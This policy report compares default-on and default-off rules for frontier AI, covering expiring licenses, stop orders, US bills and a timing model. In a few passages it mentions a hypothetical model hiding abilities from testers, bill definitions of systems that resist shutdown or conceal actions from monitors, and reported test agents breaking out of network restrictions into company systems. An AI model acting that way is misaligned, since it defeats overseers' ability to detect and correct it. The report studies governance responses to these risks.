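# Default-Off Permission Rules for Frontier AI: Licenses That Expire Unless Renewed

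## Who has to act: default-on and default-off rules

A default-off rule for frontier AI is a law or technical arrangement under which work on the most powerful AI models must stop, or may not start, unless an authority acts to permit it. Under a default-on rule, the work may continue unless an authority acts to stop it. Most existing law is default-on, and much of it gives nobody a clear power to stop anything. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Proposals to reverse the default usually rely on a license, which in some proposals expires unless the authority renews it.

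Suppose a laboratory is halfway through training a new model, and its own tests suggest that the model hides some of its abilities from testers. The laboratory reports this to a four-member commission, which needs three votes to make any decision. Two members want to halt the training, while the other two think the tests are badly built and want better ones before doing anything. If the commission can only issue stop orders, the training continues for as long as the members are deadlocked.

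In a second version of the case, the laboratory, the tests and the four members are the same, but the laboratory trains under a license that expires at the end of the month unless three members vote to renew it. They don't renew it, so the training stops, even though the members hold the same views and know no more about the model than in the first version. With stop orders, the members who doubt the evidence get their way by refusing to agree, whereas with an expiring license, the members who fear the model do.

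### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also includes danger in its definition, which covers highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They say "could" because they want rules that apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

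A definition of this kind is hard to enforce, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since repealed, set reporting thresholds at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because better data and better algorithms also make models more capable. A default-off rule depends on this proxy much more than a reporting rule does, because a developer just under a licensing threshold needs no permission at all, whereas one just under a reporting threshold only avoids some paperwork.

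Deliberation delay is the time an authority takes to agree on stopping the work once signs of danger are known. A six-month delay may be tolerable if models improve slowly. In a fast takeoff, AI capability would rise so rapidly that the rise would be over in months or less, possibly because AI systems were doing the AI research. A six-month delay could then last the whole takeoff. Researchers disagree about whether to expect a fast takeoff, but the concern has spread to people inside AI companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Because the danger of a delay depends on how fast AI improves, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want laboratories to publish both how long they take to build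 a system and how long anyone takes to check it.

The reversion outcome is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. The idea comes from the study of budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled referendums in which an official proposes a level of spending and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. For frontier AI, the equivalent of last year's budget is a freeze, in which existing models keep running but no stronger ones are trained, and the equivalent of no budget is a complete halt.

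Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the fall-back also changes what people approve. Take a voter whose ideal school budget is 100 and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection leaves the school with 80, this voter will accept any proposal up to 120. If rejection leaves it with nothing, the voter will accept anything up to 200, and an official who wants the largest possible budget will ask for 200. So the harshest fall-back may not be the safest. An authority that must either renew a license on the developer's terms or shut down every frontier laboratory may accept terms it would have refused if the alternative were a freeze. The analogy is weaker where the authority can write its own conditions into the license, because in the model only the official can make proposals.

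### Five rules, from weakest to strongest

An emergency power to stop work is at the weak end of the range. The work is lawful and continues unless the authority acts, and the authority usually has to make a formal finding of danger before it can stop the work.

A notice-and-wait rule requires the developer to notify the authority and wait a fixed period. The burden of acting then passes to the authority, which must object before the period ends or its silence counts as consent. Such rules are common in administrative law. Under the Polish government's *Silent Approval Procedure*, for instance, certain business applications count as approved if the office neither decides nor objects by the deadline. ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, calls this the positive model of administrative silence and contrasts it with a negative model, in which silence counts as a refusal.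 Most legal systems have both models.

Under a positive permission rule, the developer must apply, and the activity remains unlawful until the authority says yes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States, works under both kinds of rule, so its record shows how they differ. It handles electricity rates by notice-and-wait. In July 2021 PJM, a regional grid operator, filed a change to its pricing rules, and the commissioners split two to two on whether the change was lawful. The deadline passed on September 28 and the change took effect the next day, according to FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021). A federal appeals court later treated the deadlock as an affirmative order of the commission, according to Justia's *Electric Power Supply Association v. FERC* (2024), which meant that opponents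 could challenge it in court.

New gas pipelines, on the other hand, need a certificate from the commission. In February 2017 a resignation left FERC with two members, one short of a quorum. The Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* reports that on their last day with a quorum, the commissioners gave their staff the power to suspend rate filings, because those filings could otherwise take effect without commission action. Pipelines needed no such precaution, since nobody could approve one without a quorum. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regains ability to certificate natural gas pipelines* (2017) reports that none got a certificate for six months.

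Once an authority grants a one-time permission, the default flips, and the holder may carry on until somebody revokes the permission, which a divided commission cannot do. This weakness matters a good deal for AI. A sunset license fixes this by ending on a set date, or after a set amount of computation, unless the developer applies for renewal and the authority agrees. If the authority does nothing, work already under way must stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a technical version, in which AI chips perform very large training runs only while they hold a valid cryptographic license. If the license is time-limited, the authority can in effect revoke it by declining to issue the next one.

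The strongest rule is a moratorium that only the legislature can lift, by passing a new law. Developers cannot apply for permission, and if the legislature does nothing, the ban continues indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out an international regime close to this, in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check one another's compliance by monitoring chips. Existing models would keep running, so the reversion outcome is a freeze.

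Governments need not choose one of these rules permanently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path on which developers at first only notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they begin. Government silence lets a run go ahead at the start of this path but blocks it by the end, and a legislature that tightens the rules step by step could easily make that change without debating it.

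### Two meanings of sunset

Lawyers call any provision that expires automatically a sunset, and in debates about AI the word covers two devices with opposite effects.

When a restriction expires automatically, the government has to keep acting to keep the work stopped. If it does nothing, the developer is free to resume. The emergency orders in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, work this way. A provisional stop order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, the opening option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would work the same way if it had a fixed end date, however strict it was while it lasted.

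The other device is a permission that expires, where inaction ends the developer's freedom. Only this one is a default-off rule.

Most of the scholarship on sunsets concerns laws and agencies, so applying it to AI licenses takes some care. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, analyzes statutes that end unless Congress reauthorizes them. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* recommends sunsets for surveillance and similar powers because they change the presumption from continuing a power to ending it. A sunset license follows the same logic, but the powers that lapse in these cases belong to the government. Jones and Quandt studied sunset laws across American states in 2025 and found that they work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Their finding helps explain how sunsets work, but it isn't evidence that expiring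 licenses make a dangerous activity safer, since they looked at the gains from letting agencies and regulations lapse.

A single statute could contain both devices. For example, it could give laboratories two-year licenses and end the licensing requirement itself after ten years. A laboratory would have to stop training if the licensing authority failed to act in year two, but every laboratory could train without a license if the legislature failed to act in year ten.

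### Where the default changes the outcome

Reversing the default makes no difference in many situations. The table lists combinations of the state of the evidence and what the authority manages to do about it. In every case listed, the work is dangerous and the authority applies the same test of danger under both rules.

| Evidence of danger | The authority decides | The authority deadlocks or fails to act |
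|---|---|---|
| Clear | Work stops under either rule | Default-on: work continues. Default-off: work stops |
| Disputed | Work stops or continues as the authority decides, under either rule | Default-on: work continues. Default-off: work stops |
| Hidden | Work continues under either rule | Default-on: work continues. Default-off: work stops, for reasons unrelated to the danger |

The defaults give different results only in the right-hand column. The case for reversal therefore rests mainly on the claims that authorities will often fail to reach a decision about frontier AI in time and that, when they fail, stopping by mistake is better than continuing by mistake. Someone who expects regulators to decide promptly has little reason to want the change, and neither does someone who thinks most deadlocks will concern harmless work. Slow decisions belong in the right-hand column too, because if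 an authority takes four months to decide, the default applies for those four months.

Authorities do sometimes act quickly under a default-on rule. Perez recounts that Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and that three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from that model and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government has not published the order's legal basis. An executive department could issue the order quickly because it did not need a majority of commissioners, and deliberation delay depends heavily on how many people have to agree.

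Reversing the default helps least when the evidence is hidden. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. If a license had come up for renewal in June, the authority would probably have renewed it, because even the engineers who had seen the traffic did not yet understand it.

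The assumption of a single test matters because, in practice, a change of default tends to bring a change in the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding at a hearing. Under the licenses that Anderljung and colleagues discuss, the developer would have to demonstrate compliance with safety standards. When the evidence is disputed, a commission might unanimously conclude that nobody has shown either imminent danger or safety. It would then let the work continue under a stop-order power but end it under a license, with no deadlock in either case. That difference comes from the burden of proof, which a legislature could set separately from the default, for example by requiring the authority to renew a license unless it finds a danger. People arguing for default-off rules often conflate the two.

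### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea entered mainstream politics in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Two months later Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the fullest early treatment of the idea. They argued that licenses can prevent harm, whereas penalties come after it, and that this is why governments already require licenses in aviation, banking, power generation and drug manufacturing. They proposed a license for wide deployment of a frontier model and possibly another for developing it, because a model can be stolen before release and companies use models internally well before they sell them. They also cited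 US precedents for regulating research: experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government. But they wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) then described how licensing might work, with Microsoft holding a license for the data center and OpenAI needing one license to train a model there and another to release it. ControlAI, a campaign group, later proposed a three-tier scheme with a training license for any model above 10^25 operations.

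These proposals all required permission, but expiry was not central to them. The agency Altman proposed would have had to act to revoke a license, so if its commissioners had split two to two, the laboratory could have kept training.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the laws that passed instead mostly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. It also finds that support for requiring developers to be able to shut a model down fell after California's governor vetoed a bill with that requirement in 2024. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Even so, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration had cleared it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a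 De Facto Licensing System* says this amounts to licensing. The administration has kept its framework for such releases secret, so the public record does not show what rights a developer has if the government does not answer.

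## What AI bills and proposals do when the government stays silent

The administration can keep its framework for clearing new models secret, but a bill has to set out in public who may act, on what grounds and by when. Readers can therefore usually work out what happens if nobody acts. Six bills introduced in Congress since December 2024 cover most of the possibilities. Under four of them, work on frontier AI continues if the government does nothing. The other two are moratoriums, under which restarting work requires a decision. No published text of any of the six contains a sunset license for AI developers, although the FRONTIER Act has an annual filing requirement that somewhat resembles one.

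### Emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill from July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. The Secretary could use the power only after determining "that a covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
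- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A danger that has not yet produced one of these events is not enough. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). The Secretary therefore could not order anything of the laboratory in the earlier example, whose own tests suggest that its half-trained model hides abilities from testers, because concealment during a test is not a covered incident. The actions listed in the bill would not fit the case either, since they all concern systems in use: stopping a model from answering queries, cutting off users,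 suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down. The list is open-ended, so a Secretary might try to halt a training run after a covered incident, but would have to argue that this was a proportionate response.

The bill's coverage is also narrow. The computing used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer such a system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that trains a very powerful model but uses it only internally is therefore not covered, though the Secretary may widen the definition by rule.

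So far this is an ordinary default-on rule, but the default changes once the Secretary issues an order, which has no end date. The company may petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the silence is "deemed to be a determination in the negative". This is the negative model of administrative silence in a bill that otherwise lets work continue. The company still has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. If it disobeys the order, it faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

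The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward later the same month, covers training as well as use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations before any harm occurs, if the work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The half-trained model with hidden abilities could qualify if the Secretary explained in writing why a disaster on that scale was foreseeable.

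Unlike an order under the Kill Switch Act, a stop under this bill lapses if the Secretary does nothing further, and the schedule for keeping it in force is tight. A provisional order lasts 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40, five days remain to issue a final order.

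When a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must rule on the request before issuing a final order, and can issue that order only while the provisional order is still in force. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are "materially different". A department that missed the deadline for the ruling and was still arguing internally on day 46 would therefore lose the stop, and could not get it back on the same evidence. Deliberation delay, which usually postpones a stop, can here also end one that has already begun.

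Because a final order lasts only 90 days, the Secretary would have to act at least five times to keep a model stopped for a year: once for the provisional order, once for the final order and three times to renew it. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation carries up to ten years in prison. Under the bill, federal officials, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would therefore have to follow it if the order were based on that risk.

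Another part of the FRONTIER Act resembles a default-off rule, but renewal depends on the developer rather than the government. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must renew the statement every year. The statement contains little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government doesn't have to approve it. Every developer that filed on time and paid the fee could therefore carry on even if the authority were divided or absent. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, and the requirement applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

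The same bill would require the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal license to judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate. The organization would report at least every six months. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licenses an organization with room for clients, so if the Under Secretary licenses none, the duty never begins. An unfavorable report would not by itself stop a developer's work. An organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary would then decide whether to issue an order.

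### Review before release

Reviewing a model before its release can be far from a permission rule, even though it sounds closer to one. An example is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney introduced with four colleagues.

The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the government, notify the Under Secretary who heads the office and submit the results. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review" and must complete any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review finds that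 the developer has not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment.

The bill does not require the developer to wait out the 90 days, as a notice-and-wait rule would. Its enforcement clause bars deployment only of a model "that has been prohibited from deployment by the Under Secretary". On the text alone, a developer could submit its notice and results and release the model the same day. If the government then stayed silent for the 90 days, the release would remain lawful. This makes S. 5616 weaker than FERC's rule for electricity rates. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps fix this by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for the developer's duties, but the Secretary is not required to do so.

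The bill also sets no consequence for a late review. Silence doesn't count as approval, so a developer might still receive a prohibition on day 120, after the 90 days have run out. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are on the open internet by then, it would be too late to recall them.

As with the Kill Switch Act, the default changes after the first decision. A developer whose model is prohibited can request another review or appeal to the Secretary, each with its own 90-day deadline. The prohibition stands until someone lifts it, so government silence at this stage keeps the model off the market. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model risks up to ten years in prison, and other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The prohibition applies only to deployment, so a developer that meets the testing and cybersecurity standards may still train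 any model and use it internally.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) contains no license, although its sponsors, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, had included licensing in their 2023 framework. The bill sets up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". That subsection requires developers to take part in the program and to hand over material on request, potentially including code, training data and model weights.

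Deployment therefore depends on taking part in the tests, and not on passing them. The bill contains no pass mark. The program gives each participant a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer with a terrible report could still put the model on sale the next day. Refusing to cooperate is what would keep a model off the market, at a cost of at least $1 million a day for a developer that released it anyway. (The figure is a minimum, whereas the fines in S. 5616 have a maximum.)

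The bill is less clear about what happens if the department is slow. Suppose a developer has signed up and delivered everything the department asked for, but the testers have a four-month backlog. On the most natural reading, the developer is participating and may deploy. But the bill doesn't explain what participation involves, and if the department took it to mean completed testing, the developer couldn't deploy until the backlog cleared. The same gap would matter if the Secretary of Energy never set the program up, since nobody can take part in a program that doesn't exist. Courts might well excuse developers in that case, but the bill could easily have said so.

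The program would produce test reports for seven years and then end unless Congress renewed it, so inaction by Congress would free developers from it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and other matters. The bill might eventually lead to a permission rule, but only if a later Congress acted on the plan.

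### Moratoriums

Both bills that would halt an activity when the government stays silent come from Senator Bernie Sanders. They differ in what they halt and in who has to act before it can resume.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026; House counterpart H.R. 9442) is the plainest default-off text of the six. From the day of enactment, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" until Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions, including one that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The laws must, among other things, ensure that the government reviews and approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills. The moratorium covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site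 above 20 megawatts whose equipment is built for very dense computing, for example with liquid cooling.

Restarting construction would need a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. That requires agreement among far more people than a four-member commission, and construction stays stopped unless they agree. However, one Congress cannot prevent a later one from repealing its laws, so a future majority could end the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting the listed conditions on workers and electricity bills.

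The bill stops data center construction but allows training to continue. A laboratory with a large data center could not add or upgrade equipment, but it could keep training stronger models there indefinitely by using better algorithms or shifting computing from customers to research. The reversion outcome is thus a freeze on computing capacity, which would slow frontier AI without halting it. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those it wants Congress to pass. Since even the United States would not have such laws when the moratorium began, the export ban would probably apply to nearly every country.

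The bill has no penalty section and sets no fine or prison term. It lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits conditional on compliance, so a company that kept building would risk its next permit.

The September 2026 bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targets the models themselves. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is "up and running" and has established rules and processes for reviewing models. If the government does nothing after the pause begins, development stays halted. Casar has said the pause would not apply to all AI systems, but the summary gives no compute threshold for what counts as advanced.

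The end of this pause depends mainly on the executive branch, because developers must wait until the agency has a leader, staff and rules. The summary sets no deadline for this. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main regulations, and S. 5616 would give its new office a year, although both offices would be part of an existing department from the start. A President could prolong the pause by leaving the top post empty, much as FERC's empty seats held up pipelines for six months. A President could also end it quickly by pushing through thin rules, because the summary requires clear rules but describes no minimum standard for them.

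Once the rules exist, the default may change again. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department's silence would therefore block a release. For training, the article mentions only the submission of a plan. If submission is enough, silence would no longer block training, and a company could use an unapproved model internally.

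Neither the summary nor the press accounts mention an expiry date for these approvals or a duty to renew them. If there is neither, an approved model would stay approved until the department acted against it. According to the summary, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but officials would still have to notice a problem and agree on what to do about it.

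The bill also permanently bans some systems, with no option to obtain permission. The ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI well beyond human level. Roll Call reports that the ban also covers models with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run in advance, but not whether the finished model will deceive people. Someone has to test the model and reach a conclusion, so this part of the bill relies on official action much more than the pause does. Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call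 the "corporate death penalty".

### Where the bills stand

None of the six is law. S. 5616 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, about two weeks after Romney introduced it. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, one from each party. S. 4214 went to the same committee in March 2026 with Sanders as its only sponsor. The Sanders-Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, and Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

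The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the Congress elected in November 2026. Some of the ideas may survive in other legislation. For instance, Senator Blackburn's office has published an outline of a much broader proposal that includes an Energy Department evaluation program with the same name as the one in S. 2938.

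### Permission before training

Designs from outside government mostly require permission earlier than the bills do. The threshold for ControlAI's training license, for example, is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the approval rules for drugs and aircraft to the largest AI projects. Developers would need authorization before large-scale training and again before deployment. If the regulator never answered the first request, the project would stop before the dangerous model existed.

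Requiring a new authorization for each large training run achieves part of what a sunset license does. If the authority stops functioning, developers cannot start training their next model, although existing models stay in use. This would be effective if developers trained a new model from scratch each year, but less effective if they kept improving one model in small steps, because someone would have to decide when an update counts as a new run. An expiry date avoids that problem because it applies regardless of how updates are classified.

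*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, combines a permission rule with a ban. Aguirre sorts systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. Before training a system strong in all three respects, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. But no national authority could approve a system that used more than 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations per second in use. This cap would stay in place until governments agreed internationally to lift it, so an impasse between, say, Washington and Beijing would prolong it. Under present law, such an impasse leaves both countries' laboratories free to continue.

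China already has a permission rule for generative AI, which covers public release but not training. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The filing is formally a registration, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats it as an approval that a service needs before it opens to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, as one of the first services to be approved.

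By the end of 2024, China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them during that year. This shows that a regulator can process many applications under a permission rule, at least when it decides alone and does not need votes from a divided commission. The figures are weaker evidence about safety from frontier AI, because much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. China's measures set no deadline for a decision and do not treat silence as consent. They also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally while it waits for an answer.

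| Text | Who must act | What silence means | Does permission expire? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, to stop a system | Use continues; after an order, the system stays off | No permission needed | Systems in use |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, to stop work and to keep it stopped | Work continues; an existing order lapses | No approval needed, but developers must renew a filing yearly | Training, internal use and deployment |
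| S. 5616 | Under Secretary of Commerce, to prohibit a model | Deployment may go ahead; an existing prohibition stays | No permission needed | Deployment |
| S. 2938 | Developer, by taking part in tests | Deployment may probably go ahead | No, but the whole program ends after seven years | Deployment |
| S. 4214 | Congress, to end the moratorium | Building stays banned | No permission available | Data center construction and upgrades |
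| Sanders-Casar bill | New agency, to write rules and then approve models | Development stays paused; later, releases stay blocked | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | Development at first, then mainly deployment |
| *Certified Safe* | Regulator, to authorize training and then deployment | Work may not start | New approval for each large project | Training and deployment |
| *Keep the Future Human*, above the cap | Governments jointly, to lift the cap | Ban stays | No permission available | Training and use |
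| China's interim measures | Cyberspace Administration of China, to register a service | Public launch may not go ahead | No term set | Public services only |

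## How much delay an expiring license removes

No bill now before Congress puts an expiry date on a developer's approval, so there is no record of how quickly expiry would stop dangerous AI work. The simple timing model below gives a rough idea. It is an illustration made for this report, and its license terms are invented.

### The wait under each rule

The delay begins on the day evidence of a danger reaches the authority. Under a default-on rule, the authority's members then need some time, the deliberation delay B, to agree on a stop order. The developer needs a little longer to comply, since it must save its work and shut down the training run. The total delay is therefore B plus the compliance time.

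Under a sunset license, the wait depends on the license term, T, and the evidence cut-off, L, which is how long before expiry the authority stops taking new evidence. Some gap is hard to avoid, since staff have to check the evidence and members have to read it before they vote. For example, a license might run for a calendar year with a two-month cut-off. Evidence that arrives in September counts, and the work stops on December 31. Evidence that arrives in mid-November is too late for that renewal, so the authority renews the license and the work continues for more than thirteen months.

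Suppose that a danger is equally likely to appear on any day. Cut-offs come round once every T, so the time to the next one is anywhere from zero to T, and T/2 on average. A further L then passes between the cut-off and the expiry. The average wait is T/2 + L. The longest is T + L, when the evidence arrives just after a cut-off. The developer's wind-down time comes on top, as it does with a stop order. (L should be no longer than T, because otherwise the evidence for a renewal would close before the expiring license had even begun.)

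With a term of 12 months and a cut-off of 2 months, the average wait is 6 + 2 = 8 months and the longest is 14. With a term of 30 days and a cut-off of 7 days, the average is 15 + 7 = 22 days and the longest is 37.

These calculations don't include B, because the worried members only have to withhold their votes. For now, the model also assumes that they always recognize the danger when they see the evidence.

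Assuming that dangers appear at random understates the likely wait. Developers know the cut-off date, so a laboratory that wants a smooth renewal has a reason to start its riskiest training run the day after. Dangers from that run would then tend to appear early in the new cycle, and the wait would be closer to T + L than to the average. An authority could counter this by reserving the right to call some renewals early, at unannounced times.

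### When a license is faster than a stop order

If compliance takes equally long under both rules, it doesn't affect the comparison. The license is then faster on average when T/2 + L < B, or T < 2(B − L). If a commission takes 90 days to agree on a stop order and needs a 14-day cut-off, the term must be under 2(90 − 14) = 152 days, or about five months. An annual license with the same cut-off would take 197 days on average to stop the work, more than twice as long as the commission would take to agree. To be faster every time, the license would need a term under 76 days.

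Some authorities can stop work sooner than any expiring license would. The US Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's public release, which is shorter than any realistic evidence cut-off. But if a commission never agrees, B has no upper limit, and even a five-year license stops the work sooner.

Comparing averages therefore misses much of what a license does. If a commission agreed within ten days in nine cases out of ten and stayed deadlocked forever in the tenth, an annual license would affect only the tenth case, which nothing else would end. People who favor sunset licenses may care less about speeding up ordinary decisions than about limiting the longest delays, which a license caps at T + L no matter how much the members disagree.

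### How much AI improves during the wait

Whether eight months is a long time depends on how fast the models improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organization METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a wait of t months.

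| Rule | Average wait | Growth in time horizon | Longest wait | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month license, 2-month cut-off | 8 months | 4.7-fold | 14 months | 15-fold |
| 30-day license, 7-day cut-off | 22 days | 1.15-fold | 37 days | 1.26-fold |
| Stop order after 90 days of deliberation | 90 days | 1.8-fold | No limit if members deadlock | No limit |

In the average case, an annual license could let a laboratory go from models that can do a day's work to models that can do most of a working week's before the first halt. Under a monthly license, the models at the halt would be much like the ones that caused the alarm.

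The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put growth over eight months between 4.1-fold and 5.5-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that matters little here because the model uses only the rate of growth.

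A 4.7-fold rise is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples are not always equally hard to achieve. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. However, most of this irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range the best models passed some time ago.

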